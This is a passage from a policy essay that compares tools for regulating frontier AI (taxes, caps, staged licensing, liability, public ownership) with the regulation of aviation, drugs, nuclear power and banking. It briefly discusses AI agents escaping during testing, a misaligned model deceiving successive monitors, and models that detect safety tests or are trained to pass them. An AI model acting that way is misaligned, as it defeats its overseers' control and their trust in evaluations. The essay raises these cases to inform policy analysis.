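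Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. The government could offer a price for each flight and wait to see how many airlines accepted, but too few planes would mean disaster. It does better to order the flights, even if some of them cost more than necessary.

Each additional unit of water or electricity a data centre uses usually does about as much harm as the one before, so a tax is suitable. A cap may be better for preventing loss of control over AI. If models become uncontrollable once they pass a certain level of ability, a tax that is slightly too low could be catastrophic. A moratorium is an extreme cap that allows no models above a chosen size.

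The formula supports a cap less strongly if nobody knows where the dangerous level is. If it could lie anywhere between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>28</sup> training calculations, the *expected* harm rises gradually across that range, even though the actual harm would be sudden. The formula also compares a tax with the best possible cap, without showing where to set the cap. Someone who accepts Weitzman's reasoning could therefore support a limit far above the one in MIRI's draft agreement.

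Other features of the industry do favour a cap. A far more capable model is both more profitable and more dangerous, so caution may cost a developer most when the public most needs it. Under a tax, the developer would respond to the higher cost by taking less care, and Weitzman finds that this gives a cap an additional advantage. A tax works better when there are many different companies, because those that can reduce harm cheaply make most of the reductions. This benefit is small with only about five frontier developers, all using similar methods.

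Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that the same comparison gives each government's best choice even when pollution crosses borders and governments respond to one another, provided that their uncertainties are independent. So a country that feared a sudden catastrophe could have reason to choose a cap whatever its rivals chose, though a cap in one country would not make the others safe.

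Weitzman derived the formula for fairly small errors around a sensible plan. It works well for choosing between a tax and a cap on computing power, but poorly for deciding how much the world should give up to avoid extinction.

### Slow adoption when harm is hard to reverse

Waiting can be valuable if people learn about a danger in the meantime. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can gradually switch to a new technology. The technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that have already adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster is weak evidence that the technology is safe. Adoption should therefore begin slowly, in the sectors where the technology could do the least damage, and spread to the others later.

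In their illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20% and falls to about 8% after 20 years without one. Half of the sectors using the technology when disaster strikes cannot abandon it, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Output grows by 2% a year with the old technology. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology would raise growth to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it would raise growth to 3.8%.

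Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology also does more damage, so the harm grows faster too. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result holds only if the damage would be larger than the technology's output. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

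Companies adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector that uses the new technology can correct this if it equals:

μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g)

- μ (mu) is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster will ever happen.
- λ (lambda) is how quickly it would arrive, here 5% a year.
- η (eta) is the chance that the sector could not switch back.
- δ − γ (delta minus gamma) is the damage that falls on other people, as a multiple of Q, the technology's quality.
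- ρ − g (rho minus g) is the interest rate, here 4%, less the technology's growth rate.

In a sector where the damage would be three times output and the company would bear a third of it, the initial tax is 71% of output with the slower-growing technology and five times output with the faster one. No company would pay the higher tax, so it is in effect a ban. The tax should eventually fall towards zero if people learn about the danger faster than the technology improves.

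Taxes of this kind produce the best pace of adoption only if officials know the figures for each sector. When sectors differ only in their damage, a single rate for the whole economy can work just as well, but only if companies in the sectors that do the most harm to society also suffer most from it. This fails in Acemoglu and Lensman's example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so the platforms would be among the first to adopt it under a uniform tax. The government could then do better by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen far enough.

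These results depend on people learning about the danger even when hardly anyone uses the technology. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harm only through use, so a ban also stops the learning. It finds that liability often works better than restrictions imposed in advance. But companies in the model can switch to a different technology in the next period, and in the main version the harm is at most twice the gain from one successful round of research. Those assumptions fit a faulty hiring tool much better than an AI system that might copy itself beyond anyone's control.

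Both papers deal more with the use of AI than with its creation. Acemoglu and Lensman count damage only in sectors that have adopted the technology, so in their model a country could protect its schools by keeping AI out of them. But a superintelligent system that escaped from a laboratory would also harm schools that had never used AI. Their paper therefore gives a strong reason to introduce AI gradually into courts, schools and power grids, but only indirect support for halting training.

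### Optimistic developers and staged testing

Even a company that could pay for all the harm it caused might take too little care if it underestimated the danger. In the earlier example, full liability was enough to make a company run $400 million of tests before a release worth $1 billion. Suppose the company instead puts the chance of the $300 billion accident at only 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. It expects to pay $300 million in damages without the tests and a sixth of that, $50 million, with them. Its expected profit is $700 million if it skips the tests and $550 million if it runs them, so it skips them despite full liability.

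Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model this problem in two periods. A developer, who is more optimistic than the public, can first try its product on a limited number of people, which may reveal how harmful it is, and then decide whether to sell it to everyone. The researchers find that a charge for actual damage works perfectly if the developer and the public agree about the risks, but fails if they disagree.

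A tax based on the public's estimate of the harm does better, but it leads to trials of the wrong size. An optimistic developer expects good results from a trial and so wants to include too many people. To correct this, officials would have to adjust the tax to the developer's actual beliefs, and developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are in order to pay less. Once the trial is over, the government could still stop a harmful product by taxing away all its revenue, but this would in effect be another ban.

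Staged testing with approval solves the problem because officials don't need to know what the developer thinks.

1. If there is little uncertainty about the harm, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise it limits the trial to a set number of people, balancing what the trial might reveal against the harm it might do.
2. When the results are in, the regulator approves the product or orders the developer to withdraw it.

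In the model, this procedure leads to the best possible outcome, even if the developer could not pay for the damage. This result supports a licensing law, such as the MONITOR bill, more strongly than a law that relies on lawsuits alone.

The result assumes that the public's estimate of the danger is correct. If officials are too fearful, they will keep good products off the market. They may also give in to the companies, a risk that Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge but leave out of the model.

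A more serious limitation is that the trial itself must be fairly safe. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm grows with the number of users and that a product does no further damage once the developer has withdrawn it. These assumptions are reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a system that could escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. For such systems, the regulator would need to intervene before the developer ran the model, and perhaps before training finished. If even the smallest informative test could be catastrophic, the regulator could never safely allow the first stage, so licensing would amount to a moratorium.

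### Ownership and the qualities that contracts leave out

The economists Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue in *The Proper Scope of Government* that ownership matters mainly because a government cannot write down everything it wants from a company. Their main example is a prison. A contract can specify the number of meals and the calories in them, but it can only describe vaguely when a guard may use force. The owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. They note that regulations can also be incomplete, so their reasoning also applies to private companies under safety rules.

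In their model, a manager can work on cutting costs, which lowers quality, or on finding ways to improve quality. A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, but must bargain with the government to be paid for an improvement, and the two split the gain equally. A public manager needs the government's permission for either kind of change, and the government can hire someone else and still use some of the manager's ideas.

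| Owner | Effort on cutting costs stops when | Effort on improving quality stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private | c′ = 1 | ½β′ = 1 |
| Public | ½λ(c′ − b′) = 1 | ½λβ′ = 1 |

Here c′ is the money that one more unit of effort saves, b′ is the damage the saving does to quality, and β′ (beta) is the net gain from improving quality. A unit of effort costs 1. λ is the share of an idea's value, from 0 to 1, that the government would lose by replacing the manager. It has a different meaning from the λ in the tax formula.

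The private owner ignores the damage from further cost cuts (b′) and so cuts too much. The public manager takes that damage into account but keeps at most half the gain from any change, and therefore does too little to cut costs or develop new ideas. Which owner is better depends on how much damage the cuts do and how much society needs new ideas.

A numerical example shows how the answer can change. Suppose effort spent on cutting costs saves $20 million times the square root of the units of effort, the same formula gives the value of effort spent on improvements, each unit of effort costs $1 million, and λ is 0.5. The table shows the net benefit to society.

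| Damage for each dollar saved | Ideal | Private owner | Public owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $164 million | $135 million | $72 million |
| 80 cents | $104 million | $15 million | $46 million |

Hart and colleagues leave out cost cuts whose harm exceeds the savings, which are the most worrying ones in AI. If a private company could legally save $400 million by skipping tests that protected the public from $2.5 billion of expected harm, the government might have to pay the company to run them. The company would then have a reason to look for other dangerous cuts that it could be paid not to make.

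Laws can specify only some aspects of AI safety. A law can require a developer to guard its model weights, devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research or report an accident within 72 hours. It is much more difficult to specify how hard staff must look for signs of misalignment, or how sceptical they should be of a reassuring result. A developer could also train a model to do well on the required tests without making it safer in other situations. The case for public ownership is strongest for these matters of judgement.

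Customers can sometimes hold a provider to standards that a contract cannot enforce. Hart and colleagues expect competition to work well for schools, where parents can judge quality and move their children, but less well for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell when a hospital has saved money on their care. People who use AI are more like patients. They can see whether a model writes good software, but not whether it would resist being switched off, and some of them prefer a model that flatters them.

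The argument for private ownership is that it rewards invention. Hart and colleagues favour private weapons makers because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and new designs are extremely important. If nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, the same is true of new ideas about safety, and a public laboratory that gave its researchers little reward for them could be careful and still not find a solution. But much safety research comes from people who are not mainly motivated by money, so λ may be a poor measure of how hard they would work in a public laboratory.

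Hart and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about armed forces and nuclear weapons. A private owner of nuclear weapons could threaten to withhold them in an emergency unless the government paid a huge sum. A general could also turn on the government, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. It would have to wait for a private company to break its contract, which might be too late. A company with a superintelligent system that obeyed it would have similar power. This is a strong reason to let the state step in early, although an emergency power like the one in the SAFE AI draft might achieve that without a change of owner. The right to dismiss the manager would make no difference if the system obeyed nobody.

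In this theory ownership means control, so giving the public half the votes, as Senator Bernie Sanders proposes, might let it veto harmful cost-cutting while leaving private shareholders a reason to innovate. But the veto would cover only decisions that reached the board, and a manager can shorten a test without asking the directors.

The main results also assume that officials act in the public interest. Hart and colleagues show that a corrupt politician may privatise too much, because a buyer will pay a larger bribe for a business than a manager will pay for a job the government can take away. A politician who wants to reward supporters with jobs may keep too much under public ownership.

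### The conditions that favour each tool

The table brings these conditions together and gives a judgement of how well frontier AI meets them.

| Tool | Conditions that favour it | Fit with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The company understands the risk, can pay for the harm and expects victims to sue (Shavell) | Good for injuries to users, poor for catastrophes |
| Deposit before deployment | Courts might not be able to collect afterwards, and independent experts can certify safety (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*) | Useful for disasters that society would survive, if the certificate is reliable |
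| Tax | Officials can measure the harm, and each further unit does about the same damage (Weitzman) | Good for water and electricity, poor for loss of control |
| Cap or moratorium | Damage rises steeply beyond some point (Weitzman) | Good if superintelligence is near and uncontrollable, though nobody knows where to set the limit |
| Temporary ban on some uses | Harm is hard to reverse, and people learn about it while they wait (Acemoglu and Lensman) | Good for sensitive uses such as power grids, but does not stop dangerous training |
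| Staged testing with approval | Developers are too optimistic, and a small trial is both safe and informative (Guerreiro and colleagues) | Good for most products, poor for systems that could escape during a test |
| Public ownership | Cutting costs badly damages a quality that rules cannot specify, and new ideas matter less or public staff have good reason to pursue them (Hart and colleagues) | Mixed, because safety is hard to specify but also needs new ideas |

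## What the regulation of other dangerous industries shows

Governments have applied most of these tools for decades to private companies that build aircraft, sell medicines, run nuclear power stations or lend money. The companies kept seeking profit, but flying became far safer, drug companies had to prove that their products worked, and American nuclear plants became more reliable. Banks, however, met their legal requirements while building up losses that brought on a world recession.

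### Commercial aviation

An American manufacturer cannot sell an airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design, and each finished plane needs its own certificate before delivery. The company must therefore meet the safety rules to earn revenue from its planes. Airlines and manufacturers must report serious faults, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. Since 1976 pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it promptly, so investigators hear about near misses as well as crashes.

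MIT News' *Study* describes calculations by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the risk that a passenger boarding a flight will die. Worldwide, that risk fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly halving every decade. Barnett credits better technology, extensive training and rigorous public agencies, but the calculations do not separate their effects. Differences between countries suggest that safety depends on more than technology. Countries with the weakest records had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the safest group, although their airlines buy from many of the same manufacturers.

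Other counts also show improvement. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts the fatal accident rate for jets 60% lower in the latest decade than in the one before. Boeing's count and Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) leave out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet classified its cause. Including it would barely change Boeing's accident rate for the decade but would raise the number of deaths on board by more than a fifth.

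The system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. One of these planes crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how new flight-control software could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In both crashes that reading was wrong and the pilots could not regain control.

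Pressure to compete with a new Airbus model led Boeing to cut costs and hold to its production schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The 737 MAX updated a design from 1967, and Boeing wanted pilots to be able to switch to it without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if regulators required such training. The possible requirement thus gave Boeing a financial reason to play down the new software.

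The FAA had also handed much of the checking to Boeing. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, explain that the engineers who did this work had once reported directly to the FAA, although the manufacturer paid them. Under a later system, the manufacturer chose and managed them. One FAA inspector oversaw nearly 400 people doing delegated work at manufacturers and reviewed the work of only nine in a year. After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the plane had complied with the regulations. The House committee took this as evidence that the regulations needed fixing.

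Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and Boeing put the cost at more than $20 billion. That was far more than it could have saved by avoiding simulator training, so a company that cared only about profit should have been more careful. Large penalties do not make a company much more careful if its managers misjudge the danger.

The FAA took over the final safety checks on new 737 MAX planes in 2019 and on the 787 in 2022. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that Boeing and the agency did the checks in alternate weeks from September 2025. Their findings were similar, and the FAA returned the checks to Boeing in July 2026. A government could likewise test an AI company's evaluations by repeating some of them and comparing the results.

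### Medicines

American drug law grew out of disasters. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. A company could start selling the drug if the agency did not object by a deadline.

Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence and never approved it. But American doctors had received samples, and at least 17 American children had the defects.

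In 1962 Congress required companies to prove through controlled trials that a drug worked, and to get the FDA's active approval. Trials usually begin with a few dozen people and expand to hundreds or thousands if the early results are good. A company earns nothing from a drug until it has convincing evidence, so it has a strong reason to pay for the trials. The law greatly improved drug quality. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that had reached the market under the older law, it found that more than 1,000 lacked good evidence that they worked.

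The delay also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs each year had fallen by more than half after the law changed, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Drug development slowed in other countries too, so the law was probably responsible for only part of the fall. Estimates of lives lost to delay can also depend on drugs that later prove harmful. In the 1970s William Wardell, a prominent critic of the FDA, argued that the heart drug practolol, already on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol was later found to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew the tablets.

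Better evidence on delay comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. This suggests a well-staffed regulator can reduce delay without giving up the requirement for proof. But in the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

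Trials can also miss dangers. The painkiller Vioxx passed its trials in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after finding that it raised the risk of heart attacks. FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits, roughly two years of the drug's sales. The lawsuits penalized Merck for a danger that the approval process had missed, which fits Shavell's argument for using liability and safety rules together.

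Drug approval works as well as it does because a trial on a limited number of people can measure the outcome that matters, and because a company cannot change the drug after it is approved.

### Civil nuclear power

American nuclear plants need a government licence to operate. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both licensed and promoted nuclear power. Congress then moved licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), because critics thought an agency with both jobs would be lenient with the industry.

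The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the owners of US nuclear reactors must pay after an accident, because private companies were unwilling to build reactors without a cap. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute about $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide how to pay for any damage beyond that. Japan's Fukushima accident in 2011 cost well over $100 billion, so the cap leaves the public to bear much of the cost of the worst accidents.

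The shared payment gives owners a reason to care about one another's safety, because a company with ten reactors could owe $1.6 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the problem and reduced the cooling. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators there had made a similar mistake, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island. Little radiation escaped, but the accident destroyed a nearly new reactor and frightened the public. Every nuclear plant owner could see that another accident might end the industry.

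Before the end of the year the companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and share what they learned. It grades each plant, and chief executives hear the grades in front of their peers. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000, and no American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. More reliable plants also sold more electricity, so safety was profitable. The NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, so it is hard to say how much the mutual inspections achieved.

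The institute also relied on the NRC's power. Its own inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the institute then helped push out the company's top managers.

Public regulators can be lenient too. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant postpone a safety inspection. When workers inspected the reactor in 2002, they found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel on top of it, leaving less than a centimetre of metal to hold in the cooling water. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's finances had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay.

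Strict licensing helped make nuclear power expensive, though it was not the only cause. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate, and started running seven years late. Where coal replaced planned reactors, the safety rules may have increased total harm. Common estimates, which include Chernobyl and Fukushima, put deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity at about 0.03 for nuclear power and about 25 for coal.

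The mutual inspections suited an industry in which companies mostly served separate areas, so they could share safety methods without helping a rival take their customers. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, and some safety findings would also reveal how their models work.

### Banking before and after 2008

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called *capital*, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. International rules from 1988 required more capital for assets that regulators considered riskier. From 2002 an American bank needed $4 of capital for $100 of ordinary mortgages, but only $1.60 for $100 of securities made from similar mortgages if they had a top credit rating. The same $4 could support $250 of those securities. The rule, which was meant to encourage safety, also gave firms an incentive to turn mortgages into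 top-rated securities.

Private rating agencies decided which securities qualified. Clark and Hadfield write that investors originally paid the agencies for information, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies whose securities they rated. American regulators wrote the ratings into many of their rules but barely supervised the agencies. Courts largely protected the agencies from lawsuits by treating ratings as opinions. An agency risked losing a customer if it was too strict, and other people bore the losses if it was too lenient.

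Banks also set up separate companies to hold mortgage securities and promised to support them if they ran short of cash. The banks had to hold little or no capital against those promises, although they still carried most of the risk. When American house prices fell, the banks bore the losses. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006. Lehman Brothers reported a capital ratio of about 11%, far above the minimum, days before it collapsed in September 2008. American unemployment reached 10% the next year.

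Clark and Hadfield write that a congressional inquiry put the blame squarely on the rating agencies. The inquiry called them essential to the disaster, but it also blamed regulators, bank executives, mortgage lenders and others. Better ratings alone would not have dealt with excessive borrowing.

After the crisis, governments required banks to hold more and better capital, added a simpler limit on total borrowing, and tested whether large banks could survive a hypothetical recession. The largest American banks raised their main capital ratio from about 5% in early 2009 to more than 12%. There was no wave of bank failures in the 2020 recession, but governments gave borrowers so much support that this is a weak test of the rules.

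Some of the old problems remain. Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirements in 2023 despite large losses on its bonds, because the rules let it leave those losses out when calculating its capital. When depositors noticed, they withdrew $42 billion in one day and the bank failed. Much lending has also moved to funds and other companies outside the banking rules.

AI developers could respond to regulation in similar ways. A law based on the amount of computation used in training would encourage them to make models more capable after training, or to use several smaller models together. A law that applied only at public release would not cover models that a company uses only internally, which the SAFE AI draft would cover.

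### Regulatory capture

Companies can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. A rule worth $500 million to one company might cost each American about $1.50. The company will pay people to argue for the rule, while hardly anyone else will notice it. Officials also depend on companies for information and may hope to work for them later.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that a central AI regulator would be especially open to this kind of influence. Officials would tend to defer to developers because the technology is complex and developers know much more about it. Ball is even more worried about pressure from other industries. Lawyers, doctors, schools and media companies could lobby one powerful agency to protect them from AI, for example by requiring a licensed professional to check any AI answer in their field. Ball thinks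 elected politicians should settle such conflicts openly. Government is also slow to adopt new technology, and Congress often fails to fund even agencies that both parties support.

The 737 MAX and Davis-Besse cases support the first part of this argument. The second part is a weaker objection to a narrow frontier regulator, because an agency with power only over catastrophic risks would have no authority to protect lawyers from competition, although its powers might grow over time. Even without an agency, the industries could lobby Congress and state legislatures directly.

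A private inspector can be captured just as easily. The rating agencies were independent companies, and Boeing's staff did the checks the FAA had delegated. Oversight failed in both cases partly because the checkers depended for their income on the companies they were checking. A central regulator at least doesn't need to keep any particular company as a customer.

### Private regulators that compete

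Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield propose a market in regulation. Clark worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, and he later co-founded Anthropic.

1. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each with its own way of achieving those results.
3. Every company in the industry must choose one of them and pay for its services, but may switch to another.
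4. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

The regulators would compete to be cheaper and less burdensome, while the government held them all to the same safety standard. Clark and Hadfield hope this would draw money and engineers into inventing better methods of oversight, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems. The government would have to supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

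Ball builds on this idea but would make it voluntary. A developer that met a private body's standards and passed its yearly audit would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, and it would remain liable if one of its models escaped during testing and harmed strangers. If the government found a private body negligent and revoked its licence, all its clients would lose their protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient body.

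Some evidence for private inspection is encouraging. IATA reports that airlines on the register of its safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other airlines. Careful airlines are probably more likely to join, so the whole difference cannot be due to the audit. Clark and Hadfield point to a programme in which Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the same private audits of medical device makers. An auditor would find it harder to capture five governments than one. The number of makers taking part grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 by August 2018, which shows that companies liked the programme, but Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to judge its effect on safety.

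A market of this kind would be difficult to try in frontier AI, which has only about five developers. If three private regulators split them, each would have one or two clients and could lose half or all of its income by offending one. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that competition would be hard to sustain among so few companies. The market would work better for the thousands of businesses that use AI in medicine, transport or finance.

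Officials might also hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence. If one body certified three of the five developers, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. Clark and Hadfield describe the same difficulty with the rating agencies, whose ratings were written into so many rules that regulators could not easily stop using them. A private system therefore still needs a well-funded public agency that is willing to act.

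### How far the comparison with AI holds

Four conditions helped regulators in these industries: they could count accidents, society survived the failures, products changed slowly, and experts mostly agreed on how to test them. Banking, where regulatory failures were the most expensive, met these conditions least well because its products changed quickly and its official measure of risk was poor.

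Some harms from AI are *countable accidents*. Officials can count break-ins by AI agents or injuries from bad medical advice if companies have to report them. Nobody can count catastrophes from loss of control, because none has happened, and a clean record offers limited reassurance. If every release carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance that developers could release 300 frontier models without one. A 1% risk was enough to make the release in the earlier example not worth it for society, and newer models may be more dangerous than those 300.

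Aviation faces a similar problem. Accident counts cannot show that a new design meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, because all commercial jets together have flown only about two billion hours since 1959, by Boeing's count. Engineers therefore test parts and calculate how often they would fail together. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion. The 737 MAX lacked this protection because its software relied on one sensor.

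AI developers also use several layers of protection, but they cannot multiply the layers' failure rates as confidently. Sensor failures are not deliberate, whereas a misaligned model that learned to deceive one monitor might deliberately deceive the others in the same way.

*Survivable failures* let the other industries improve their rules after disasters. Thalidomide, Three Mile Island and the 2008 financial crisis all led to important reforms. AI companies and governments can learn in the same way from hacking incidents or harmful advice, but they might not get that chance after an attack with an engineered disease or a loss of control over superintelligence.

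The *product cycle* is much faster in AI. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that Boeing announced the largest version of the 737 MAX in 2017 and the FAA approved it only in October 2026, after thousands of hours of test flights. Ball notes that developers update some AI models almost weekly, and that a new capability can become about ten times cheaper within a year. An approval could soon be out of date, so Ball prefers regulating the whole company, including its internal research, to approving each model. Bank supervisors already work this way, with mixed results.

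Agreed tests exist for some AI capabilities. Evaluators can measure how well a model breaks into computers, and a trial could compare its medical advice with a doctor's. No accepted test exists for misalignment in a highly capable model. Clark and Hadfield mention carmakers whose software detected an official emissions test and changed how the engine ran. An AI model that recognised a safety test might similarly change its behaviour, without being programmed to.

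The table applies these conditions to the main accidents and attacks that people fear from AI.

| Harm | Can officials count it? | Would society survive a failure? | Is there a good test? | Closest industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice that injures users | Yes, with good reporting | Yes | Yes, for many uses | Medicines |
| Break-ins by AI agents | Yes, with good reporting | Usually | Partly | Aviation |
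| Help with biological weapons | Too rare for useful statistics | Perhaps not | Partly, by measuring what help a model gives | Nuclear power |
| Loss of control over superintelligence | Only near misses in weaker systems | Perhaps not | No | None |

Lost jobs and higher electricity bills do not fit this comparison, because they can result from AI products working exactly as intended.

Regulation can create some of the missing conditions. Controlled trials became the standard test for medicines largely because laws made them compulsory, and aviation has good accident statistics because governments require investigations. Even so, IATA finds that for accidents in 2019–2023, countries completed only 63% of reports as international rules require. Laws could likewise make AI companies report near misses, pay for research into better tests and wait longer between models. Regulators could then handle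 most accidents with AI products much as they handle faulty drugs or aircraft. For superintelligence, they would need a reliable test before the first serious failure, and none of the four industries had one that early.

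## Safety records under public and private owners

Most aircraft makers, drug companies and American banks are private, so the history of regulating them cannot show whether public owners would have been more careful. Better evidence comes from industries where public bodies and companies do the same work, or where the owners' reasons to seek profit changed. This evidence suggests that removing the profit motive does not make an organisation safe, and that the effect of strengthening it can range from harmless to deadly, depending on the industry.

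### Public bodies and companies under the same rules

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares how well American public bodies and companies obeyed two laws. For the Clean Air Act, the study covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Public bodies owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it covers 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Public bodies owned 89% of them. The comparison adjusts for state, year, facility size, earlier violations, and the wealth and population of the surrounding county.

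| Outcome in a year | Average | Difference under public ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital breaks an air-pollution rule | 11% | 9% more likely |
| Power plant or hospital has a serious or persistent violation | 5% | 20% more likely |
| Health violations at a water utility | 0.15 | 14% more |
| Monitoring violations at a water utility | 0.69 | 29% more |

These differences are modest. A public water utility would have about one extra health violation every 50 years, and one extra monitoring violation every five or six years. Monitoring violations, such as failing to test the water on time, are probably the better measure of management, since a utility can break a health limit just because it draws on a dirty river.

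Regulators were also more lenient with public bodies. A public power plant or hospital that broke the air-pollution rules was about as likely as a private one to be sanctioned in some way, but about 20% less likely to be fined. Public water utilities also faced formal action slightly less often, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

The main weakness is that owners were not assigned at random. Public hospitals and utilities often serve places that companies avoid, and county averages may not fully account for this. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that reports under the Clean Air Act, the difference between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant. Violations are also an imperfect measure of harm. But officials who are lenient with public bodies may record fewer of their violations, so the true gap may be larger. Konisky has warned against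 drawing simplistic conclusions from the results, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

### Why governments are harder to regulate

A regulator influences a company mostly through money. A company that breaks the rules may be fined, lose customers and see its share price fall, and in extreme cases the regulator can close it. A company that obeys can often pass the cost on to its customers. Konisky and Teodoro argue that these incentives work less well on a public body.

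The manager of a public utility needs politicians' support to raise water bills or taxes for new equipment, and voters notice a higher bill sooner than a neglected pipe. The public that the regulator is meant to protect also pays for any fine. If a regulator fined a national AI laboratory $1 billion, the Treasury would receive the money, and Congress would then have to give the laboratory another $1 billion or let it do less work. Nor can a regulator credibly threaten to close an organisation if the country depends on it. As Konisky and Teodoro point out, the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business for polluting.

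Public bodies also have allies in the legislature. In the 1970s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power producer, wanted to finish a dam that threatened an endangered fish. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency in 1978, and the next year Congress exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act. Companies lobby for exemptions too, but Konisky and Teodoro expect public agencies to get them more often.

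The law sometimes protects a public owner from penalties. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the federal Department of Energy for past pollution at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly given up the government's immunity. Later that year, Congress allowed such fines for hazardous waste. A law nationalising an AI developer could likewise subject it to the same licences and penalties as a private one, but it could not stop the developer's political allies from asking for exceptions.

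The comparison with AI is imperfect because water companies and many electricity companies are monopolies, whose regulators let them recover the cost of safety through higher prices. An AI company that raised prices to pay for precautions might lose its customers to rivals that skipped them. Private ownership may therefore look better in these industries than it would among competing AI companies.

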